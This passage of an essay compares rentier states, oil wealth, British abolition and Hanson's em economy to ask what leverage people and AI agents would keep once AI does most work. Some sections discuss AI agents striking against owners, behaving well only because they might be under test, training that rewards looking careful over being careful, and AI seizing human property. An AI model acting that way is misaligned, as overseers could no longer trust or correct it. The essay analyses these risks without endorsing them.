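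A bigger problem is that oil states differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without it. When Ross allowed for the Arabian Peninsula's distinct history, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. In a footnote he reports that the effect was no longer significant in a stricter test that used only changes within each country over time. But that test ignores every difference between countries that stayed constant over those 26 years, including much of the difference between Kuwait and Denmark.

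In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that reliance on oil or minerals makes countries more authoritarian. They used data going back to 1800 to follow individual countries before and after they came to rely on these resources, and compared each country with an estimate of how it would have developed without them. Countries did not become more authoritarian as their reliance grew, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

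Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries and began to receive profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. This fits Beblawi's condition that the government must be the main recipient of the money.

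The reply is persuasive about timing, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence. In those decades, many dictatorships without oil became democracies, and fewer of those with oil did. This is stronger evidence that oil helps dictators survive than that it destroys established democracies.

Oil may help democracy in some places. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that Latin America's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize. Dunning argues that rich landowners and industrialists have less to fear from voters when oil revenue funds public spending. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, oil reduces the taxes that the elite expects to pay after conceding the vote. This requires an elite whose wealth lies outside the oil industry, which was much more common in Latin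 America than in the Gulf.

### The few people an oil state still needs

Iran's shah spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military. In late 1978, during the protests against his rule, oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's oil production. They were a tiny part of the workforce, but nobody could quickly replace them. The shah fled in January 1979, and the army declared itself neutral a few weeks later.

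The oil workers' strike helped bring down a government, but the Islamic Republic that followed gave Iranians few liberal rights. Even so, the strike shows that a state can need very few of its subjects and still be vulnerable to them. To be safe from such pressure, a ruler would also have to be able to replace the engineers and soldiers.

### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway's fuel exports were worth 13 percent of its GDP in 1995, slightly more than Iran's 12 percent in 1983, but oil did not visibly harm its democracy. One reason is that Norway was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil in the North Sea in 1969. It had had a constitution since 1814 and votes for all men and women since 1913. An elected parliament decided who could drill, how to tax them and what to do with the proceeds. It later put most of the money into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001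 governments have followed a rule of spending only about as much as the fund's expected real return.

Kuwait's ruler was already distributing oil money in the 1950s, before Kuwaitis first elected a national assembly in 1963. Later emirs have suspended the assembly several times. Norwegian politicians who wanted to spend the oil money without parliament's consent would have had to overthrow a government that most citizens supported, whereas Kuwait's rulers controlled the money from the start.

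But Norway's government never stopped needing its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes, and the army relies on conscripts. Norway was also rich by world standards when it found oil, and Ross estimated that oil does little harm in rich countries. Its history suggests that established institutions can keep control of a windfall while the government still depends on workers and taxpayers. No sizeable democracy has yet lost that dependence, so we don't know whether such institutions would last without it.

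### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that advanced AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. Like Garfinkel, they expect people to lose their leverage once machines do most work more cheaply. Companies and governments would earn their income from AI, much as Kuwait earns its income from wells, and would have little reason to pay for people's education and health. Drago and Laine recommend developing AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, spreading it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions before the change happens. Norway's experience supports the last recommendation.

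Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. If AI gradually replaces people in all three, people could lose control over their future even if no AI system tries to seize power. They accept that governments could tax AI profits to keep people from starving, but argue that a state funded this way "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

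The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect. Even with oil money, the shah needed workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse to fire, but AI systems could do the work of both.

### Does the rent have to come from abroad?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reject the comparison in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a general defence of markets and democracy in the far future. They point out that Beblawi's argument requires rent from abroad. Beblawi wrote that even a large domestic rent does not make a rentier economy. They also argue that if citizens owned the AI systems, the government would need their cooperation to collect taxes. Owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, just as workers can strike today.

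They are right about Beblawi's definition, but his reason for requiring that the rent come from abroad matters more. He argued that a domestic rent cannot last without a productive sector at home to pay it. Landlords, for example, can collect rent only if their tenants grow something. If AI systems did the producing, some people could live on domestic rent without the country needing other people's work. A government that owned those systems could live on domestic income and need its citizens as little as Kuwait's government does.

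Citizen ownership is a stronger point, but a machine is easier to seize than a person's skill. Suppose a citizen's AI system earns £100 a year and the government takes £30 in tax. If she switches it off in protest, the government loses £30. But if the government seizes the machine and runs it badly, losing a fifth of the output, it collects £80, so it would profit from the seizure even if she had always paid her taxes. Forcing a striking nurse to work would gain it much less, because careful work is hard to force.

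A citizen who owns AI has more leverage over the government if she can move it abroad, like the merchant in Bates and Lien's theory. She could send a copy of the software to another country in minutes, but it would need hardware to run on, and data centres are hard to move. If she can't move her AI, she depends on courts to reverse a seizure and voters to punish it. Citizen-owned AI would therefore protect people best in countries that already have liberal institutions, which are the countries Goldstein and Salib have in mind.

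They add that ownership partly depends on policy. Voters facing unemployment would demand redistribution, and people who received enough money could buy AI systems. The government would then depend on many citizens for its revenue. This could work if people's ownership became secure. But Kuwait also gave its citizens the right to buy shares in new companies, and its government continued to rely on oil revenue. People gain leverage over a government only if their property produces income that the government cannot easily get without them.

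### If the state or one firm owns the AI

Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy might work very differently if the government owned a single dominant AI system. In response to the comparison with oil, they point to Norway, where the state controls much of the oil but needs voters' consent and private companies' help to extract it. A government with a sufficiently capable AI system would not need the companies. Voters' consent would then be the only thing it needed from others, and that need alone would have to hold it in check.

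Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about a single private company owning all the AI. They use selectorate theory, which explains leaders' policies by how many supporters the leaders need to stay in office. A dictator may need only a few generals, whom he can buy with money and houses. An elected leader needs about half the voters, so services for everyone win more support than individual favours, as in Lizzeri and Persico's account. Such a leader could therefore tax or seize the company and spend the proceeds on the public. They think this arrangement would be stable as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the country's wealth.

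The argument assumes that the leader still needs half the voters, which the rentier argument disputes. A company that produced almost everything would supply nearly all of the government's revenue, and perhaps also the systems that ran its offices and armed forces, which it could threaten to shut down. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites stage coups when they lose too much under democracy, and such a company could lose nearly everything it had. Bates and Lien's theory predicts that a government will defer to whoever pays its taxes, here the company. The government could seize the company much more easily while people still ran the ministries and the army than after the company's systems had replaced them.

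Goldstein and Salib also consider a world in which billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour to pay for energy and compute. The government would depend on taxes from the agents, so it would have a reason to protect their property and contracts. People who owned nothing the government needed would have to rely on their votes. But if the state controlled all the compute, the agents could not leave, and the state could hold them in place as Russian landowners held their peasants.

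## The end of the British slave trade: rights for people with little leverage

The enslaved Africans who grew sugar in Britain's Caribbean colonies had almost no bargaining power. They could not leave, and troops and armed planters put down revolts. The planters needed their labour but could replace anyone who died or resisted. Deaths exceeded births in most of the colonies, and new captives from Africa made up the difference. Yet Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free nearly 800,000 people. This is among the hardest cases to explain by material conditions alone.

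### The campaign

The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape write in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but almost nobody campaigned against it before the 1780s. In the Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes a gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. Many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing.

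In 1787 a committee in London began to coordinate local groups around the country. They published accounts of conditions on slave ships and collected signatures on petitions to Parliament, which people without the vote could also sign. In 1788 they sent 102 petitions with more than 60,000 signatures, and in 1791 and 1792 they sent 519, signed by about 390,000 people, nearly a fifth of all adult men. The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. During the war with revolutionary France conservatives came to see every reform as dangerous, and bills kept failing until a more sympathetic government took office in 1806.

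Campaigners expected the 1807 ban on the slave trade to lead to the end of slavery. Planters could no longer buy replacements, but they did not treat enslaved workers any better. As in Russia, labor scarcity did little for workers who could not leave to work elsewhere.

A second campaign, for emancipation, began in 1823. By 1831 it had 1,300 local societies, which asked parliamentary candidates to pledge their support and published lists of those who refused. Voters elected between 140 and 200 pledged candidates in 1832. The next year Parliament received more than 5,000 petitions with almost 1.5 million signatures, nearly twice the number of voters in Britain. One roll, almost half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

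The resulting law gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved nothing. It also required the formerly enslaved to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years. After more petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

### Was slavery already failing?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that abolition followed the economic decline of the sugar colonies. Their soil was exhausted, their owners were in debt, and they survived only because British law protected them from foreign competitors. He dated the decline from the American Revolution, which cut off the islands' food supply. Food prices doubled, and 15,000 enslaved people died of famine in Jamaica between 1780 and 1787. In Williams's view, the colonies then produced more sugar than they could sell, and an industrializing Britain no longer needed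 them. He acknowledged the abolitionists' skill as propagandists but thought overproduction was the decisive cause of abolition.

The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Parliament had damaged a growing business. Using overseas trade figures, as Williams had, he found that the value of trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. These colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked at about 21 percent between 1803 and 1807. British ships carried 52 percent of the Africans transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. The decline came after abolition, when sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent over 35 years while output in competing slave economies rose by more than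 210 percent.

Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, defends part of Williams's argument. Both sides of the debate had used London sugar prices, which included the cost of shipping. War made freight and insurance more expensive, so the London price could rise while planters earned less. Wartime inflation also made prices look higher than they were. Ryden used Jamaican prices, adjusted for inflation, and found a long decline during the eighteenth century that steepened after a brief rise during the Haitian Revolution.

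Ryden's figures make it easier to believe that many planters were in trouble by 1807, but not that their trouble caused abolition. The planters and merchants of the West India lobby opposed the ban, and traders would have abandoned an unprofitable trade without a ban. Parliament could have removed the duties that protected British sugar if it had wanted to stop supporting an outdated industry, but it kept them until 1846, while paying to free the enslaved workers. Kaufmann and Pape consider the idea that decline caused abolition discredited, though the essay in The New York Review of Books points out that Drescher and his supporters never explained why so many people at the time thought the islands were declining.

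### What abolition cost Britain

Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades as well as its own. The Royal Navy patrolled the African coast, and British diplomats bribed or threatened other governments into signing treaties. In 1850 the navy attacked slave ships in Brazilian harbours. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mainly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year between 1808 and 1867.

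| Source of loss | Percent of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

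These items add up to 1.95 percent. That differs from the stated total by the amount listed for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods sold to slave traders.

Most of the estimate is lost business, so it depends on what would have happened without abolition. Ships, money and sailors that left the slave trade could earn money elsewhere, and an estimate that did not subtract those earnings would be too high. Some of the compensation also stayed in Britain, where many of the slave owners lived. The first three items, which the government paid directly, come to 0.22 percent, about what rich countries spent on development aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. By this narrow measure the campaign was not uniquely expensive, but governments sending aid today do not expect thousands of their own people to die, and Britain also risked conflict with France and the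 United States.

The benefits were smaller than campaigners had hoped. The essay in The New York Review of Books cites the historian David Eltis's estimate that British pressure prevented the transport of about 290,000 people between 1811 and 1860, while roughly 2.25 million reached the Americas. Kaufmann and Pape still credit Britain with eventually eliminating about 80 percent of the trade, because British coercion led Brazil and Cuba to enforce their own bans.

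### Why Parliament agreed

The Commons had only about thirty committed abolitionists, nicknamed the Saints, so they needed help from politicians with other priorities. Kaufmann and Pape attribute abolition mainly to the balance of power between those politicians. In 1807 conservatives wanted to look responsive to the public without enlarging the electorate or giving Catholics equal rights, and abolition was the easiest reform to concede. The Whigs, the more reform-minded party, supported it because it was the most they could get. The Saints would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they could not trade votes as politicians often do. Both parties instead helped them in return for a share in a popular cause, which Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll".

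By 1833 the abolitionists had more direct power. Their strongest support came from Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 6 percent of adults, but many Dissenters were tradesmen, artisans or farmers who gained the vote in 1832. After that, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were 4 to 16 points apart in vote share, so either could lose office if the Dissenters turned against it.

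Dissenters had no obvious economic reason to oppose slavery, and as consumers and taxpayers they paid for abolishing it. But they had grievances against the Church of England, which collected tithes from them, and against laws that barred them from universities and many public offices. They saw bishops, aristocrats and planters as parts of one corrupt system. The Church owned two plantations in Barbados, and planters harassed Dissenting missionaries. Many Dissenters also believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and some Britons thought he had already begun by taking away the American colonies.

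Kaufmann and Pape conclude from the British case alone that concern for foreigners is almost never enough to make a country accept heavy costs, and that campaigns asking for such sacrifices succeed as part of a movement to reform the country itself. Drescher puts more weight on the breadth of the movement, which crossed lines of class, party and religion. In 1787 about two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the first petition. Dissenters' votes explain much of what Parliament did, but many signers had no vote and belonged to no Dissenting church.

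### Revolts

Enslaved people had some leverage, and in Haiti they won personal freedom by making it too difficult to keep them enslaved by force. They rose against their owners in 1791, when Haiti was the French colony of Saint-Domingue. Britain sent troops to take the colony in 1793 and withdrew them five years later after losing thousands of men, mostly to disease. In 1804 the former slaves founded the independent state of Haiti.

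In the British colonies, revolts had less direct effects. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work or took up arms at the end of 1831, and planters' militias killed hundreds of them. The militias also burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, which outraged Dissenters in Britain just before they gained the vote. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, warned of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued.

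Fear of revolt may have made emancipation look safer than delay, but it could also lead to repression. A slave revolt in Cuba in 1844 led to harsh treatment of free Black people and a law against searching plantations for illegally imported slaves. France freed the slaves in its colonies during its revolution, but Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 wherever his army could impose it. The planters defeated the Jamaican revolt, but it helped bring freedom within a few years largely because it had sympathizers among British voters. That revolt cannot explain why Parliament banned the trade a generation earlier, or why Parliament paid to stop the trade to Brazil, where a revolt would have done Britain little harm.

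### Abolitionists with votes, and a rich country

A defender of the material explanation can also point out that Parliament largely gave way to people it needed, the petitioners and voters in Britain. This explains much of the timing. The Great Reform Act gave votes to men whose support the elite wanted, and those men used their votes to free enslaved people, whom the elite had no need to please. But the leverage of the petitioners and voters does not explain what they asked for. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

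Eltis suggests a material reason why the ideal itself spread. Earlier writers on the economy had favoured low wages and strict laws to make the poor work, and some had proposed enslaving beggars. By the late eighteenth century, employers were learning that people worked harder when higher wages let them buy things they wanted, so free labour looked both profitable and decent. This may help explain why industrial towns were receptive to the campaign, though not why they supported it in the colonies, where forced labour was still profitable. After emancipation, British planters found that free workers would not accept the old conditions, and their costs rose.

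Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on the naval patrols, which brought Britain no direct economic benefit. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. A member's ideology may partly reflect his voters' opinions, but then those voters were supporting an expensive policy that brought them no direct economic benefit.

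Britain could also afford to be generous. It was rich, its navy had no equal, and the cost was spread over millions of taxpayers and consumers. From 1835 to 1846, high duties on foreign sugar kept out cheaper sugar grown by slaves and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, though they also protected British planters. But Britain's generosity had limits. In 1846 Parliament began to equalize the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Sugar production grew rapidly in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s more than 78,000 enslaved people were leaving West Africa each year. Britain's textile mills also depended on cotton grown by slaves until the American Civil War.

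Material conditions therefore explain when Parliament acted, what it was willing to pay and why the owners received the compensation, but not why so many people with nothing to gain wanted abolition. Ideals can extend rights to groups without leverage, but only once people in power share those ideals. Whether AI agents would inherit them from human writing is a separate question.

### Severely disabled people

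People with severe intellectual disabilities have even less leverage than enslaved plantation workers, because few employers or governments need their labour and few of them can organize. In the United States, many lived in overcrowded state institutions until the 1970s, and courts had allowed states to sterilize them. In 1975, Congress found that about a million disabled children received no public schooling, and it passed a law entitling every disabled child to a free and appropriate education.

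Most of the pressure for this law came from parents, who could vote, hire lawyers and speak to newspapers. They had formed a national association in 1950, and in 1971 they sued Pennsylvania for excluding their children from school. Their lawyers relied on the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools, so one group's legal victory helped another group that could not have won it alone. As with abolition, people with power acted for people without it. But the parents had a personal stake, and anyone may become disabled or have a disabled child. The Sheffield cutlers had no such stake in abolition, so it is stronger evidence for the effect of ideals.

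Disabled children's right to an education has also been expensive to honour. Congress promised to cover up to 40 percent of the average cost of a pupil's education for each disabled child, but it has usually paid less than half of that. Other disabled people could apply pressure themselves, and in 1977 activists occupied a federal office in San Francisco for nearly four weeks until the government issued rules against discrimination.

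In Germany, the people in power held the opposite ideals. The Nazi government regarded disabled people as a burden, and between 1940 and 1941 it killed about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from his pulpit, and Hitler, who needed Catholics' support for the war, ordered the gassing to stop. Doctors went on killing patients less openly, by starvation and drugs, until the war ended.

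## Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers

Caribbean planters could replace a worker who died or resisted, but they had to wait for a slave ship and pay for each captive. Employers who could copy their workers would avoid most of that delay and expense. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society built on such copying. He imagines that scientists learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls the result an "em", short for emulation. An em has the memories, skills and habits of the person scanned, and employers can copy it as they would any AI agent.

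Ems do nearly all the work in this society, and the economy doubles in size every few weeks. Most ems live in a few hot cities packed with computer hardware, meet in virtual offices and work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Many are short-lived copies that do one task and then end. Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per hour worked as a copy that ends after eight hours of work. Ordinary humans earn almost nothing by working and live on their investments.

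Hanson assumed that brain emulation would arrive long before AI could match people. He told io9 that AI might take two to four centuries to do so at the pace he had seen. AI has since advanced far faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages requires only that employers can copy workers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AI in general. AI workers can multiply as fast as factories can make hardware for them, so wages fall unless technology and other kinds of capital keep pace.

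### How copying sets the wage

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) illustrates the process with a contract lawyer who exists as software. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to support itself, so she agrees only if the wage would give it a life worth living. Each new copy adds a lawyer to the market and pushes the wage down a little. She can keep accepting such offers until the wage falls to the lowest level at which she thinks a copy's life is worthwhile. Lawyers who want more than that lose their work, and a large share of all contract lawyers are now copies of her. A few people like her are enough to set the wage for a whole profession. Investors speed this up, because capable people who accept low pay are the most likely to repay a loan for their hardware.

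Hanson's interview with io9 gives the resulting wage as a sum:

w = h + T/n + p,

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs £10 a day, training a lawyer costs £2 million, each copy works for a thousand days, and p is 30 pence a day. With ten copies, each has to earn £200 a day to repay the training, so the wage is £210.30. With ten thousand copies the training costs 20 pence a day each, and the wage is £10.50. The lawyer is just as skilled in both cases.

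Most of the extra pay that talented people earn today would disappear, because the best lawyer could be copied as easily as any other. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of hardware costs once a thousand people had been scanned and researchers had found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

In a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, Hanson bases this on the assumptions that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing. Copies of the same person might well organize. He suggested in 1994 that they could agree to limit their numbers and keep their price up, but copies of someone else with the same skill could then undercut them. Similarly, he told io9 that employers would evade a minimum wage with hidden copies, and that places with high minimum wages would lose business to places without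 them.

### A strike by 10,000 agents

A worker's leverage depends partly on the cost of replacing her. Suppose 10,000 trained people each earn £200 a day and bring their firm £300, and they strike for higher pay. Recruiting and training a replacement takes 100 working days and £10,000, and the firm pays trainees the full wage. For each position, the firm would lose £10,000 in profit and spend £30,000 on recruitment, training and wages, so replacing everyone would cost £400 million. The firm would do better to give each striker an extra £30 a day for the next 1,000 working days, which would cost £300 million.

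Now suppose AI agents do the same work, bring the same profit of £100 a day each, and run on the firm's own machines. The firm shuts the strikers down, loads 10,000 copies of one willing agent, and is working again in an hour. The lost hour costs about £42,000 if the agents work around the clock. If testing the willing agent first costs another £10,000, the strike costs the firm about £5 per position. The firm would refuse a rise of even a penny a day, because over a thousand days that would cost £10 per position.

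The firm does need a willing agent to copy. If the strikers are all copies of one agent, they may share its grievance. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time, so the firm could restart an agent from a backup made before the grievance arose. But the same mind in the same circumstances might well strike again, and the firm would then have to improve its conditions, retrain it or use a different one.

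Scarce compute would help striking agents that own their machines or have leases that the firm cannot cancel, but not those that run on the firm's machines, because a striker that shuts down frees the hardware its replacement needs. If the firm needed 30 days to find other machines, it would lose £3,000 in profit per position.

Scarcity would also raise the rent that idle agents pay. At the £10.50 wage above, an agent has 30 pence a day left after paying for hardware and training, so one day without work uses up more than a month's savings. Hanson's estimate is loose enough to also allow for wages staying 50 percent above the cost of hardware, in which case two days' work would pay for one day on strike.

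Agents would also have leverage if they held knowledge that the firm could not copy. Suppose each has spent months getting to know a different client and controls the only copy of its file. A replacement needs 100 days with the client to learn the same things, because thinking faster doesn't make the client talk faster. Over that time, the firm loses £10,000 in profit on each position and pays £1,000 to run the trainee. But if all the agents knew the same things, the firm could train one spare in advance and copy it when a strike began. If the firm held the strikers' files, it could copy what they know, though the copies might have the same grievance.

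| Who strikes | Delay | Cost per position | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 100 working days | £40,000 | £400 million |
| Agents on the firm's machines | 1 hour | £5 | £52,000 |
| Agents that control their machines, when compute is scarce | 30 days | £3,000 | £30 million |
| Agents that each have unique knowledge | 100 days | £11,000 | £110 million |

The figures are invented, and a firm in a competitive market might make much less profit per agent. But the agents' leverage came from controlling machines or files, and either kind of control would depend on someone enforcing the agents' property rights.

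### Leaving when existence costs money

A human worker who quits has her body and may have a family who will feed her, but an AI agent that quits still needs compute, so its outside option depends on who owns the hardware.

If humans own the agents, an agent has no right to leave. It might copy its file to another company's machines, but whoever runs them could treat it as badly as its first owner, just as a runaway serf could end up under another violent lord. Hanson warned that pirates might steal a copy of someone, make millions more, and torture them into working as slaves. The risk of rebellion still gives owners some reason for restraint. Hanson thought it especially unwise to treat software minds as property, because slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled, while groups that mix with the rest of society rarely do.

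If one AI or bloc controls all the compute, other agents must work on its terms or not run. It might still treat them well if it wanted them to work hard, but no rival could offer them anything better.

Self-owning agents can quit a bad employer or change their supplier of compute. But if copying has driven every wage close to the cost of hardware, every employer pays about the same, so changing jobs protects agents from cruel treatment but doesn't lift them out of poverty.

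Savings would give a self-owning agent another way to avoid slavery. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an agent can live on very little by running slowly. Suppose the economy doubles every 30 days and savings grow at the same rate, about 2.3 percent a day. Savings of £10, which would pay for one day at full speed, would then earn 23 pence a day, enough to run indefinitely at about one forty-third of full speed. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, expects some ems to run more slowly instead of falling into slavery. But this option would last only as long as courts protected small savings and the economy kept growing. Hanson says instability would limit how long slow retirees survive.

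### Work that is hard to check

Hanson argues, as Domar did about the peasants of western Europe, that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. In the example above, an owner would have to pay for hardware and training anyway, so owning the lawyer would save at most 30 pence a day, and guarding her could easily cost more. Employers would therefore lose little if a law banned slavery.

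The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees with Hanson about how employers would treat ems. Caplan (2016) asks why anyone would copy ordinary people instead of humble workaholics who serve without complaint. *Robin's Turing Test*, a post on Caplan's blog, adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't need to spend resources frightening them. Caplan also thinks copying would let owners find out how much an em can do. In another post, he suggests making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and punishing all later copies that do worse.

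If this worked, it would remove the protection that Fenoaltea attributed to careful work. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replied that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work, and that workers who must be creative or take initiative need other motives. He also reviewed the economics of slavery and found that owners tended to allow slaves in complex jobs more control over their work and some income of their own. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the review's statements were wrong and others disputable.

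Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that test copies show what a worker can do only if the tasks stay much the same. He added that a human owner who checked once a day would see a typical em once every three or four years of its life. This makes human control harder, but fast ems could do the checking instead. Hanson also expects ems to agree to occasional tests in simulations they cannot tell from reality, so an em in an unusual situation would behave well in case it was a test.

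Work that is hard to check would therefore still need willing workers, but employers might get them through selection or training instead of by granting rights. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that competition between digital minds could favour those that are more committed to their work, enjoy it more, or are more afraid of doing it badly. An agent that loves its job may work carefully even for an owner who could delete it at any time.

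Trainers have to recognize good work to reward it. Where careful work is hard to tell from work that merely looks careful, training may produce agents that are good at looking careful. Trainers can reduce the problem by using tasks whose answers they already know, but the willingness to work carefully that agents learn on those tasks may not carry over to others. If it doesn't, employers might have to offer agents something they want, such as pay they can keep or a say in how they are run. For now, this limit on training seems the most likely source of leverage for agents that own nothing.

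### Aristocrats and industrialists

Some writers expect AI workers to end up richer and more powerful than their human owners, although the argument so far suggests they would be weak. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares humans living on AI's earnings to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor or irrelevant.

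Millidge argues that landlords lost ground because new industries needed new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers. A landlord could not easily buy a share of every promising business, and he knew less than an industrialist about what a factory on his land would earn, so he could not charge rent high enough to take all the profit. Investors also have little control over the managers who run their companies, which would matter even more if the managers were AI agents that thought faster than the investors and could coordinate better.

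Millidge adds that even a small loss compounds. If owners kept 99 percent of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they would have half of it after 69 rounds. If they kept only 50 percent, which he thinks may be more than incumbents manage today, they would have less than 1 percent after seven. Faster growth shortens each round. Millidge doesn't expect this to make humans poor, since a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a fortune.

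Matthew Barnett takes up the comparison and considers this kind of peaceful displacement acceptable. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, aristocrats were individuals rather than a class with one interest, and many gained from industry or became industrialists themselves. Humans could likewise prosper in an economy led by AI agents, who on this view deserve a share of control over the future, just as human children do.

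In the same discussion, one person doubts the history, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another answers that most noble families have disappeared from view. Nobles can stay rich after losing power, and the loss of power is Millidge's main claim. There is also evidence that capital can entrench its owners. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes Thomas Piketty's finding that larger fortunes tend to earn higher returns, partly because their owners can hire better managers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, predicts that AI that replaces labour will further entrench existing powers.

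The comparison with industrialists depends on AI agents being able to keep some of what they earn. Industrialists displaced landlords by reinvesting their profits. Tenant farmers had done the productive work but paid nearly all their surplus in rent, and they had not displaced anyone. Ems with wages close to the cost of their hardware look more like the tenants. A few ems might found companies and grow rich from ideas that nobody had copied yet, but owned agents could not. One commenter notes that if AI systems were fully loyal to their owners, it would be as if many of the industrialists had worked to enrich the aristocrats. Millidge accepts that humans could keep control by preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

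The speed of ems could make human property owners less secure. Caplan, assuming for the sake of argument that ems are as independent as Hanson describes, notes that they live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 percent. This assumes that the chance is the same for every generation, but a long habit of respecting property might make later generations less likely to try.

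Even if AI agents displaced their owners, most of the agents might not gain rights against one another. After industrialists gained power in Britain, most of their workers had to wait decades for the vote. A few rich agents could rule over a great many that earned only enough to keep running.

### Wealth and strict values

Poverty may also affect which rights people want. Hanson argues that turning foragers into farmers took strong cultural pressure, which weakens as people grow richer. In his account, rich liberal societies have therefore moved back towards foragers' values, while poor subsistence farmers have more conservative ones. Ems would be poor, so he expects them to move back towards farmers' values. They would tend to be religious and hard-working, flatter their bosses more and criticize them less, and accept more punishment at work. On this view, much of modern liberalism depends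 on wealth. Assadi raises the related possibility that the present age of wealth is a brief interval between two long periods in which people struggle to survive and have little to spare for anything else they value.

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the amount of energy people can obtain favours certain kinds of society, and that those societies favour certain values. Foragers had little energy and lived in small groups that valued equality but tolerated a good deal of violence. Farmers had more energy, and their larger societies worked better when people accepted rank, kings and the authority of men over women. Fossil fuels created economies that work best with free movement, open markets and educated workers, and people came to value equality and condemn violence.

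Caplan objects that income and conservatism are barely correlated, because richer people are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replies that he relied on studies of whole countries, whose culture and wealth are strongly correlated. Both could be right, since a pattern among countries need not hold among the people within one. A correlation among countries also doesn't show that wealth causes liberal values, and there are exceptions such as India, a long-standing democracy that was poor for decades.

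Foragers complicate Hanson's argument. They had few possessions, yet he describes their values as closer to those of rich liberals, so poverty alone cannot produce strict values. Something about farming must have contributed, perhaps stored harvests that people could steal or land they could not leave. We can only guess whether an economy of copied workers would have the same effect.

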